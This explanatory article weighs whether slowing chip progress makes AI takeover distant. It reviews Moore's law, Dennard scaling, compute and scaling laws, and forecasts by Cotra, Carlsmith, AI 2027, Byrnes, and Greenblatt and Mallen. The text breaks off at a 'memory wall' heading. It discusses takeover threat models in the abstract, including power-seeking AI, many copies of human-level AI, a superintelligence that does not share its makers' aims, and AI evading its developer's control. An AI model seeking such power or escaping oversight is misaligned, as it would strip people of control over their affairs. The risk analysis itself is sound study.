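# Moore's Law and Whether AI Needs Further Breakthroughs Before It Could Cause Large-Scale Harm

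## What are Moore's law, compute and AI takeover?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the electrical switches that carry out a chip's calculations. For half a century engineers kept shrinking them, which made computers faster and cheaper at a pace that industries could plan around. Artificial intelligence (AI) benefited too, because today's systems learn by doing enormous amounts of arithmetic. An AI takeover is a scenario in which AI systems gain irreversible control over human affairs. Some people argue that takeover is a remote prospect because chips are about to stop improving and nobody has the theory needed to make up for it. They conclude that the harm AI already does should come first.

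### What Moore wrote

In April 1965, a trade magazine published a short article by Gordon Moore, who ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of silicon chips. The article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), was as much about cost as about size. An integrated circuit is one piece of silicon that carries many components, such as transistors and resistors. Putting more components on the same piece spreads the cost of the silicon and its package, so each component gets cheaper. Past some point, though, so many of the finished circuits contain a flaw that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, that cost was lowest at about 50 components per circuit.

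Moore claimed that this cheapest size had roughly doubled every year and would probably keep doubling for at least ten more years, reaching 65,000 components by 1975. He also expected the cost of a single component to fall to a tenth by 1970. He had little evidence for the trend. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, counts only four real data points on the famous graph, for circuits of 8, 16, 32 and 64 components in the years 1962 to 1965. Doubling 64 ten times gives 65,536, which is roughly Moore's figure for 1975.

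The forecast held up. By 1975 Moore was at Intel, the chip company he had co-founded, and in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) he examined why the number of components on the most complex circuits had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. The growth came from three trends multiplied together. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 combined. The remaining factor of roughly 100 came from what Moore called "device and circuit cleverness", which largely meant wasting less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps between components. Moore expected the first two trends to continue, but this cleverness was nearly used up, and he doubted it could give more than another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade, and this became the best-known version of the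 law.

### Three quantities under one name

Intel's *Press Kit* on Moore's law now describes a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost", which makes it a claim about cost as well as transistor numbers. LessWrong Wiki's *Moore's law* traces the popular version, a doubling every 18 months, to David House, an Intel executive who was talking about the overall performance of chips rather than the number of transistors. Brooks lists further variants for switching speed, memory and disk storage.

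For AI, it helps to distinguish the number of transistors per chip from the cost per transistor. In *Are we reaching the limits of Moore's Law?*, Miller, a historian of the chip industry, says the first chip on the market had four transistors and a chip in a then-new iPhone had 15 billion. The cost per transistor can behave quite differently, because the machines that print ever-smaller transistors keep getting more expensive. Miller gives about $150 million for one of the lithography machines that all advanced chips need, and about $20 billion for a chip factory. He says the fall in cost per transistor had slowed or even stalled over the preceding decade, while the number per chip kept rising.

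Another measure is price-performance, the calculating speed that one dollar of chips buys. It can improve even if the price of a transistor stays the same, if designers arrange the transistors to suit one kind of work. Miller's example is the chip built for AI, which does a narrow range of arithmetic very fast. AI developers care most directly about price-performance, since they are paying for arithmetic. Whether Moore's law has ended depends on the measure used, as Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* also notes.

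### Training, running and compute

A current AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and rules for combining them with an input to produce an output. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a prediction of the next token. Training begins with random parameters. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, measures how far its prediction was from the actual next token, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The average error is called the loss. Developers then usually train the model further, for instance by rewarding it when it solves a programming task.

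Running the trained model, called inference, uses its parameters without changing them. A single answer takes very little compute compared with training, but serving millions of users, or running thousands of AI agents for hours each, takes a lot in total.

Compute is the amount of calculation that training or running an AI model takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) uses a rule from earlier work that training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this rule, training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in practice, the run takes 12 million seconds, a little under five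 months. With 50,000 such chips, it takes about four weeks. Moore's law affects how fast each chip is and what it costs. The number of chips a developer can use also depends on budgets, factories and electricity.

What does the extra compute buy? Here the standard reference is Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who found that the loss of a language model falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as the model, its training data or its compute grows, provided that none of the three holds the others back. A measured regularity of this kind is a scaling law. In a common form it reads

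$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ the compute, $L_{\infty}$ a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to their experiments. The exponent $\alpha$ tends to be small. Take 0.05 for illustration. Ten times the compute then removes only about 11 percent of the loss above the floor, and removing half of it takes about a million times the compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly stresses that large multiples of compute can bring only modest falls in loss. It also treats the law as a local fit to data, with slopes that differ from one experimental setting to another. And the loss is only an average error at prediction. Nobody can read off the curve at what loss a model will start to write working programs, or do anything else in particular.

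Hardware is only part of the account, because methods improve too. Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. Go back to the developer with the run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and suppose that a year later new methods reach any given capability with a third of the compute that the old ones needed. Suppose also that the next run uses four times as much physical compute, 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, so it is now three times that figure, 1.44 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The new model should be about as good as one that the developer had trained by the old methods with twelve times the original compute. (These growth figures are made up. Only the arithmetic matters here.)

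### Superintelligence, takeover and large-scale harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a computer system that far outdoes people at thinking "in virtually all domains of interest", a definition quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025). Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023), four AI researchers writing in the magazine *Noema*, use a lower bar, an AI that is generally better than humans at almost any cognitive task, and call even defining the word a fraught exercise. The stricter sense, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, is more useful for asking how far off superintelligence might be. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser and more modest term for AI that roughly matches people across the range of cognitive tasks.

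Takeover means that AI systems, alone or with human allies, gain control that other people can no longer reverse. This could happen without anyone being killed. An AI is takeover-capable if it would have a serious chance of succeeding if it tried. That depends on its ability, but also on how many copies are running, what they have access to and how well people defend themselves. Superintelligence refers only to a level of ability. An AI might therefore in principle be takeover-capable without being superintelligent, and a superintelligent AI might be too well contained to take over.

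Large-scale harm needs a number, and legislators have supplied one. California's Senate Bill 53, in force as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk" and to report serious incidents to the state. According to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly gives the same figures. The model must also be doing one of three things:

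- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would just cover the imaginary run above. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity of the federal government. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify* that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

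The definition counts deaths or damage only if they come "from a single incident". If AI-written fraud took $2,000 from each of a million people, one at a time, the total would be $2 billion, twice the threshold, but the definition would exclude it because each incident is far too small. It would also exclude bad medical advice that contributes to one death in each of several hundred towns. This is a serious gap when comparing present dangers with future ones, since much of what people blame on existing AI is scattered in this way. Large-scale harm is therefore better taken to mean harm on the scale of many deaths, or of a billion dollars or more, whether it comes from one event or adds up over many.

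### The argument from the end of Moore's law

People have used Moore's law to make predictions about AI since at least 2017. An AIwire article that year called it the real reason AI would not overtake humanity, arguing that forecasts of superintelligence by 2040 simply extended forty years of exponential growth that could not last. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on an effective altruism forum, also begins with the slowing of Moore's law, then adds limits on algorithms and training data.

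A more recent and more technical version comes from Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI known for methods of running large models on modest hardware. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, starts by claiming that steady improvement in any field takes exponentially growing resources. For years, the graphics processing units (GPUs) used to train AI also improved exponentially, so developers got steady gains for steadily rising spending. Dettmers holds that GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018, and that the one-off features added since, such as storing numbers with 16 bits, then 8, then 4, are now exhausted. He argues that smaller transistors don't help much either, because the bottleneck is moving data in and out of memory rather than arithmetic. Without further help from the hardware, developers have to cover the exponentially growing cost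 themselves. "We have maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left", he wrote in December 2025. Dettmers never mentions Moore's law by name, but he says that growth in price-performance has ended, which is the claim his argument needs.

Dettmers concludes that superintelligence is a fantasy. Brookings and Richards and colleagues are more cautious about that, but both would put more urgent risks first. Brookings considers superintelligence remote, partly because many researchers doubt that the dominant approach can reach even general intelligence, and wants policymakers to devote most of their effort to those more urgent risks. Richards and colleagues name mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse among them. They also regard mass death from the misuse of ordinary AI as a real possibility. Together, these pieces form an argument in six steps.

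1. Takeover needs AI far more capable than today's.
2. AI that capable needs much more hardware or new theory.
3. Hardware progress is ending, and the theory is not in sight.
4. So takeover is distant.
5. Existing systems already do harm.
6. So present harms are more pressing.

"New theory" in step 2 means a theoretical breakthrough, an idea about how to build or train AI that would not come from scaling up and refining known methods. A training procedure that does the same job with a third of the compute is ordinary software progress. A way for a model to keep learning from experience for years, as a person does, might count as a breakthrough, depending on how people arrive at it. Step 2 therefore assumes that ordinary software progress would not be enough by itself. Both halves of step 3 have to hold, because either more hardware or new theory would suffice.

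Steps 1 to 3 support step 4, and steps 4 and 5 together support step 6. Step 6 also assumes, though the list doesn't say so, that a distant danger deserves less of people's effort now and that work on takeover takes effort away from work on present harms. Richards and colleagues argue for this openly. They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that researchers have limited attention. They compare takeover to asteroid strikes, a known threat to the species on which the world spends relatively little, because a strike is unlikely and the money would have to come from more pressing problems such as climate change.

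## What do takeover scenarios assume about hardware and ideas?

According to steps 1 and 2 of the argument, a takeover would require AI far more capable than today's, and building that AI would require much more hardware or new theory. Forecasters disagree widely about both requirements. Early forecasters relied on chips getting ever cheaper. Later ones also factored in spending and better algorithms, and in some recent scenarios existing chips would be enough.

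### Computers as fast as brains

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needs about a billion instructions per second to detect edges and movement as well as the human retina does. Because the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina, he reasoned that matching the whole brain would take roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He then extrapolated from the past growth of computing per dollar and concluded that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s.

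The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the same kind of curve. In books published in 1999 and 2005, he predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029, and the second book put the "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence transforms civilisation, at 2045. His predictions did not depend on Moore's law itself lasting. Computing per dollar had been growing exponentially since the tabulating machines of about 1900, through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and he expected a new kind of hardware to continue the trend once flat silicon chips reached their limits.

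The hardware arrived roughly on schedule. A top gaming graphics card of early 2023 performed a little under 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about what Moravec had said was needed. But nobody had a program that would run a human-level mind on the card.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had warned of this gap. In *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) argued that the software would require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, which does not advance in step with hardware. They described a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it. Breakthroughs come irregularly, so nobody can predict their timing by extrapolation. In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) replied that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book and had cited only an essay from 2001.

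Allen and Greaves were right that faster chips would not be enough, but they overestimated how much theory useful AI would require. AI Impacts' summary of their argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, lists three ways to get the necessary software: understanding the brain, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts objects that he offered only impressions of how fast the fields were moving, and that slow progress toward a distant goal doesn't by itself rule out reaching it by a given date. Fifteen years later, scientists still lack a deep theory of cognition, but developers have trained language models to predict text, and those models can hold conversations and write programs. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is still three years away.

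### Cotra's forecast

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that in 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra forecast the date of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such AI with the algorithms of 2020, and then when a developer could afford that much effective compute.

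Cotra estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and assumed that an equally capable model would need ten times that to run, since engineers tend to build less efficient things than evolution does. Cotra then used scaling laws to estimate the compute needed for training, which depended heavily on how long the model has to act before it finds out whether it did well. Training would take about 10³⁰ FLOP if the model gets feedback every second, and a million times as much if it has to wait nearly two weeks. Cotra also used other "biological anchors", from the compute of one brain over 32 years of life (about 10²⁴ FLOP) to that of all the animal brains in evolutionary history (about 10⁴¹). Cotra gave each anchor a weight and reserved 10 percent for the possibility that none of them would be adequate.

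For the supply of effective compute, Cotra assumed that:

- the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years;
- spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double about every two years up to a ceiling of about 1 percent of the largest economy's output;
- better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years.

The median came out around 2050.

That date now looks late. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the expected rate multiplies effective compute by 600 and the actual rate by 140,000. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of compute were close. Most of the error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200 percent a year rather than the assumed 30 percent. Cotra had based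 that assumption mainly on one experiment with image classifiers, and had acknowledged that algorithms were the least researched part of the model.

At the time, the blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's Bio Anchors model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Astral Codex Ten replies that AI is on track to reach general intelligence before Moore's law breaks down, in which case its end matters little. Putting the corrected growth rates into researcher Tom Davidson's later version of the model moves the date to 2030, but the result still depends on an estimate of how much compute is enough, which can't be settled by measuring past growth. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, an answer to the same post, calls this estimate the hard part and says that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

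### From capable AI to takeover

Cotra's forecast covers only capability. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, uses six premises to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. The first, which Carlsmith gave 65 percent, is that people will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI that outperforms the best humans at important tasks, makes and carries out plans, and understands the power it could gain. The probability of each later premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. The second and third are that developers will have strong incentives to build such systems (80 percent), and that systems that don't seek power against their developers' wishes will be much harder to build than ones that do but are still tempting to use (40 percent). The last three are that some systems will seek power and do over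 a trillion dollars of damage (65 percent), that this will grow until humanity permanently loses control (40 percent), and that the loss will be an existential catastrophe (95 percent). The six probabilities multiply to about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

Only the first premise depends on chips or new ideas. If the end of Moore's law halved the probability of that premise and left the other five unchanged, the original estimate would fall to about 2.5 percent, a risk that many people would still take seriously.

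*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and several colleagues published in April 2025, describes a much faster and more specific scenario. (Scott Alexander also writes Astral Codex Ten, so the blog is not a neutral source on short timelines.) In the scenario, AI agents substantially speed up research on algorithms by the middle of 2027, and by the end of that year a superintelligence exists that does not share its makers' aims. A supplement on hardware, *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), examines bottlenecks in the supply of chips and projects that the world's AI compute will grow about tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. It also projects a training run of about 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2026. This growth is rapid but roughly in line with the industry's existing pace. The explosive progress in the scenario comes from AI agents improving software, which requires many discoveries, though perhaps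 no theoretical breakthrough.

The scenario's decisive year has not begun, so its central forecast remains untested. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind it, has already become less optimistic about hardware. In 2025 it estimated that AI computing would reach 435 gigawatts of electrical power worldwide by 2030. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to another scenario, Europe 2031, follows the group's forthcoming work in projecting slower growth, mainly because of limits on the most advanced lithography machines. It projects that annual growth in compute, now 2.2-fold, down from 3.4-fold, will fall to 1.25-fold by 2031. The total would still rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031.

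### A missing method and the chips to run it

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, agrees with the sceptics that something is missing, and doesn't expect language models to reach superintelligence at any scale. But Byrnes draws the opposite conclusion from theirs, believing that the missing piece is a learning algorithm like the one in the human cortex, which would need very little compute.

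*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) starts from Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses every second, and argues for the lower part of the range. If each signal is equivalent to about one FLOP, 10¹⁴ FLOP per second should be more than enough. Byrnes thinks the true need could be far lower, because programmers who understood the brain's algorithm could run it without simulating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers vastly faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. On this basis, Byrnes gives a 75 percent chance that one gaming PC of January 2023 could run an AI as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, after a few years of work on efficiency.

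Those odds are Byrnes's own judgement. Byrnes admits to giving no justification for the saving from not simulating neurons, perhaps a factor of 100. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus at the time was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 3,000 times 10¹⁴. Metaculus also asked about a lower standard of human-level AI. Byrnes also has no good explanation for why the estimated ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times lower when based on brains than when based on language models.

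If Byrnes is anywhere near right, the end of Moore's law gives no protection, because there is already what forecasters call a hardware overhang, a stock of chips large enough that developers could scale up a new method without waiting for more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than four million H100s, a standard AI chip, at the end of 2025, and that a great deal of AI compute lay outside the top laboratories. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If each mind needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, four million H100s in full use could run 40 million human-level AIs. At the Metaculus figure, they could run about 13,000. A very different algorithm might also run badly on chips designed for today's models, which would shrink the overhang.

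Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies the same idea to less exotic breakthroughs. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, and ChatGPT followed five years later. Developers spent most of that time scaling up the models. A laboratory that found an equally important design in 2030 would already own the chips needed to scale it up.

How long might such a discovery take? Astral Codex Ten uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, if the last breakthrough came $a$ years ago, the chance of waiting more than another $t$ years is

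$$P(T>t)=\frac{a}{a+t}$$

The rule gives a 25 percent chance of a new breakthrough within $a/3$ years, where $a$ is the age of the last one. That is three years for the transformer, which is nine years old in 2026, and about five for modern deep learning, which the post dates to 2010. The rule is very rough because it uses only the age of the last breakthrough, and it doesn't indicate whether the next breakthrough would be the one that takeover-capable AI needs. Still, the claim that AI needs a new theory doesn't show that takeover is distant without an estimate of when that theory will arrive.

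### Many copies of human-level AI

A takeover might not require AI that is smarter than a capable person. One thought experiment involves a population of skilled workers, as large as humanity, living on another planet and trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. The worry is that an AI company could create something like this population soon after training its first human-level model.

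The chips that trained a model can then run copies of it. Running a hypothetical model trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, so the compute from that training run could process 60 trillion tokens. A worker who processes ten tokens a second for 2,000 hours a year gets through 72 million tokens. The chips could therefore do more than 800,000 years of such work in the time the training took.

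Earlier estimates of the AI workforce ran to tens or hundreds of millions of human equivalents. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the first generation may be far smaller. Newer models get better answers by using much more compute on each problem, so the first AI to match top experts may be expensive to run. In a rough example, a developer has $15 million worth of compute per hour, human experts cost $300 an hour, and an equally good AI costs ten times as much. The developer can then run 5,000 AIs at once, and because they work about four times as many hours as people, they do the work of about 20,000 human experts.

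A workforce of 20,000 is closer to a large company than to a rival civilisation, but it might not stay that small for long. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cost about a hundredth as much as the roughly comparable GPT-4, which the company had trained a year and a half earlier, though he admits that this is an unusually striking case. If efficiency improved 50-fold in a year, the 20,000 would become a million without any extra chips. In this scenario, a hardware shortage would make the first workforce smaller, but how much protection that offered would depend on how quickly better software made up the difference.

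### Could takeover come before a boom in chip production?

Greenblatt and Mallen ask whether leading developers, while staying competitive, could build AI powerful enough to plausibly take over before they had used AI to raise the production of compute more than tenfold. This bears directly on the hardware half of step 2. The tenfold increase is on top of the long-running trend, which already includes growing investment and better chips. It includes gains from AI that works on chips directly and AI that earns the money to pay for them, but not gains from factories switching from phone chips to AI chips. At the time, AI accounted for only about 15 percent of the most advanced production at TSMC, the main manufacturer, so switching alone could have kept AI chip production doubling every year or so for several more years.

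They chose this threshold because a chip boom would be hard to miss. New factories take years to build, whereas Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months. If OpenAI were selling AI labour to ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, everyone could see that AI was transforming the economy, and ASML and the Dutch government would have a say in what happened next. Without a chip boom, the world might get much less warning.

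Greenblatt and Mallen define a takeover-capable AI as one that would have more than a 25 percent chance of succeeding, with some reasonable set of allies, if nobody else had powerful AI. That chance is the one they would estimate from the information available to the US government at the time. Success means that the AI's coalition ends up in practical control of most resources. The AI may act alone, help its developers seize power or join forces with an adversary of the United States. Ordinary intervention in visible human institutions must also be unable to stop it, and it must have enough chips to run on.

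They put the chance that this is feasible without the chip boom at about 75 percent, and the chance that it actually happens that way at about 60 percent. Both figures assume that AI surpasses top human experts before 2040. Together, the figures imply that if developers can do without the boom, there is about an 80 percent chance they will, because expanding chip production is slow and difficult. They describe the numbers as a personal judgement that they might well change on reflection.

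They see several routes:

- AI improves its own software in an accelerating loop, with no increase in hardware.
- AI gives software research a single large push, with no such loop, and the push is enough.
- Ordinary progress in software and hardware happens to bring rapid gains in ability at the critical stage.
- The developer buys many more of the chips that existing factories can make, which is the hardware overhang again.
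- A large advance in algorithms opens up a new area full of easy improvements, as the reasoning models o1 and o3 seemed to do in 2024.
- Competitors are far behind, because of secrecy or regulation, so that even slow progress suffices.

Only the advance in algorithms looks much like a theoretical breakthrough, and it is a modest example because developers made it by refining their existing language models.

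One problem with the definition, raised in the replies, is that AI at the time may already have counted as takeover-capable. A leading company that knew no one else would ever get powerful AI would have an enormous advantage, and might have a 25 percent chance of eventually taking over. Greenblatt and Mallen concede that the notion is awkward. Another proposed definition sets the threshold where plausible action on human institutions within a few months could no longer prevent a takeover. This is closer to the ordinary meaning, but it makes the estimates harder to interpret because they were given with the first definition.

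Another reply disputes the 75 percent figure. In the past, AI progressed because hardware, spending and algorithms all grew together. Hardware production always expanded more slowly than algorithms improved, and the historical trend already includes that, so it is unclear why algorithms would suddenly pull ahead at the level of ability that makes takeover possible. Greenblatt answers that AI able to do research might improve its own software fast enough for this to happen, and gives that roughly even odds. Another objection is that measurements of algorithmic progress mostly capture doing familiar tasks with less compute, rather than becoming able to do new ones.

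The estimates also have limited bearing on Moore's law, because Greenblatt and Mallen ask whether AI must first push chip production far above its trend, but not what happens if the trend stops. A stall would close off or slow some routes, and the 60 percent estimate would then be too high, but the software routes would remain open.

### If chips, money or theory fall short

Chip performance per dollar might stop improving, developers might stop increasing their spending on chips, or researchers might never find the missing theory. The forecasters did not analyze all of these cases, so the entries below are inferences from each forecaster's assumptions.

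| Scenario | Chips stop improving | Spending stops growing | No theoretical breakthrough arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec and Kurzweil | Moravec's target is already met; Kurzweil's later dates slip badly | Little change, since they extrapolated computing per dollar | Fails, if Allen was right about the software |
| Cotra | Later, with growth from spending and algorithms only | Later, with growth from cheaper chips and algorithms only | Little change, unless none of the anchors is enough |
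| Carlsmith | First premise less likely by 2070 | First premise less likely by 2070 | First premise less likely, if known methods fall short |
| AI 2027 | Slower, though developers can buy more chips of the same kind | Slower, with fewer chips for experiments | Little change, if AI researchers can keep refining known methods |
| Byrnes | Almost no change | Almost no change | Does not happen |
| Many copies of human-level AI | Fewer copies at first | Fewer copies at first | Happens only if known methods reach human level |
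| Greenblatt and Mallen | Less likely; software routes and bulk buying remain | Less likely; software routes remain | One route closes and the others remain |

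## Is Moore's law over, and have AI chips stopped improving?

Moore's law has slowed, and by one estimate the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011. But the computing speed a dollar buys in AI chips still rose by about half each year from 2023 to 2025, which counts against the claim at the start of step 3 of the argument that hardware progress is ending. Most of that gain came from using transistors better rather than making them cheaper, and experts disagree about how much longer designers can keep improving chips this way.

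### When smaller also meant faster

For about thirty years, a smaller transistor was also a faster one that used less power. The IBM engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues explained why in 1974. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor $s$ and lower its voltage $V$ by the same factor. Its capacitance $C$, the charge it takes on for each volt, also falls by $s$, and it can switch $s$ times as often. The power it draws is proportional to $CV^2f$, where $f$ is the switching frequency, so the new power is proportional to

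$$\frac{C}{s}\cdot\frac{V^2}{s^2}\cdot sf=\frac{CV^2f}{s^2}$$

The transistor's area also shrinks by $s^2$, so a square millimetre of chip draws the same power as before. With $s$ = 1.4, each new generation of chips fitted twice as many transistors into the same space and ran them 40 percent faster without getting hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor built for a very low voltage never quite turns off, and the current leaking through it rises exponentially as designers lower the threshold at which it switches. Voltages therefore stalled at around one volt. If the voltage stays fixed, a smaller, faster transistor draws as much power as the old one, so packing twice as many into the same area doubles the heat. To avoid this, manufacturers gave up on higher clock speeds. *The Transistor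 Cliff* (Constantin, June 2023) reports that clock speeds have been flat since 2004.

The extra transistors went into more processing cores working side by side, which helps little when each step of a program depends on the last. But a neural network mostly multiplies matrices, and this work splits into thousands of independent sums, so AI was held back less than most software.

### Slower growth and dearer transistors

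Engineers kept making transistors smaller after Dennard scaling ended. The cost was another matter. According to Constantin, who uses figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 with the "28 nanometre" generation. By the "3 nanometre" generation it had climbed back to a level last seen around 2005. (These names are marketing. In a 3-nanometre chip, the gate that controls the current is really 16 to 18 nanometres long.)

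The number of transistors on a chip has fallen behind too. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) presents the first results from a new database of processors, built with colleagues at MIT. Its main graph compares the transistor counts of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, with a doubling every two years from 1975 to 2025. Koomey concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". A small slowdown makes a large difference over fifty years, because doubling every two years multiplies the count by about 34 million, and doubling every 2.2 years by only about 7 million. The graph covers CPUs, though, and AI developers mostly buy other chips.

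Constantin cites a 2015 estimate that random heat would start flipping silicon transistors once their gates shrank to 4 to 5 nanometres long. Lithography, which uses light to print transistors, cannot produce features much finer than the light's wavelength, and the chair of the industry's planning body expected it to reach its limits around 2029. Manufacturers can also stack transistors in layers. Two-layer CPUs with 40 percent more transistors in the same area went on sale in 2021, and *New '3D' Computer Chips Could Extend Moore's Law, Study Shows* (Nield, 2026) describes work at the University of Illinois on laying thin silicon membranes on top of a wafer. Stacking saves space, but a factory still has to make every layer, and heat from the lower layers still has to escape.

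The laws of physics themselves leave more room. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

$$E_{\min}=k_BT\ln 2$$

of heat, where $T$ is the absolute temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an analysis in *MIT Technology Review*, puts today's chips less than six orders of magnitude above this minimum, or somewhat under a million times. If efficiency doubled every two and a half years, closing a gap of a million would take about fifty years.

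Ordinary chips won't reach Landauer's limit, because random heat can easily flip a bit that switches with barely more than the minimum energy, and much of a chip's power goes into pushing signals along wires. Laboratory devices can get much closer. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that flips for an estimated five times the limit, but only at −269°C. Even a perfect refrigerator would use about 70 joules to remove each joule of heat at that temperature, and real ones need far more. Manufacturing difficulties and costs are likely to stop chipmakers long before Landauer's limit does.

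### Better use of the same transistors

A general-purpose processor uses many of its transistors to control which operations run next. A neural network repeats the same few operations, so designers can devote more of the chip to those. The most important step was the matrix unit, which multiplies two small blocks of numbers at once instead of handling the numbers one by one. NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, calls this unit a Tensor Core.

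In a 2023 buying guide, Dettmers works through a simplified example of multiplying two 32-by-32 matrices. Fetching the numbers from the GPU's main memory takes 200 clock cycles. Without Tensor Cores, the chip then makes eight reads from a small, fast memory next to the cores, at 34 cycles each, and does eight rounds of arithmetic, at 4 cycles each, for a total of 504 cycles. With Tensor Cores, it needs only one 34-cycle read and one cycle of arithmetic, for a total of 235.

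Designers also shortened the numbers that chips calculate with. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 different values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Halving the length halves the data that the chip has to move, and usually lets it do at least twice as many operations per second. Neural networks still work well with shorter numbers, especially if the chip stores a shared scale factor with each small block of them. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports training a model with 405 billion parameters 1.9 times as fast with 4-bit as with 8-bit arithmetic. Converting a finished model, DeepSeek-R1, to 4 bits lowered its score on a knowledge test from 85 to 84 and raised its score on a mathematics contest from 89 to 91. These figures come from NVIDIA, which sells the chips. Results also depend on the details of the format, and a rival 4-bit format needed 36 percent more training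 text to reach the same loss.

A speed comparison can overstate how much a new chip has improved if the new chip uses fewer bits per number than the old one. NVIDIA measured matrix multiplication seven times as fast on its Blackwell Ultra chips as on the previous Hopper generation, which includes the H100. But Hopper chips don't support 4-bit arithmetic, so part of the gain comes from Blackwell Ultra using 4-bit numbers, which are less precise and take less work to multiply.

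Finally, the chips grew. A lithography machine can print only a limited area at once, so NVIDIA joins two full-size pieces of silicon, called dies, into one Blackwell package. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, notes that NVIDIA decided to count dies instead of packages as GPUs starting with its next generation, so a rack with the same 72 packages as before would be called NVL144. Comparisons of "one GPU" across generations therefore depend on whether the seller is counting dies or packages.

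### The memory wall

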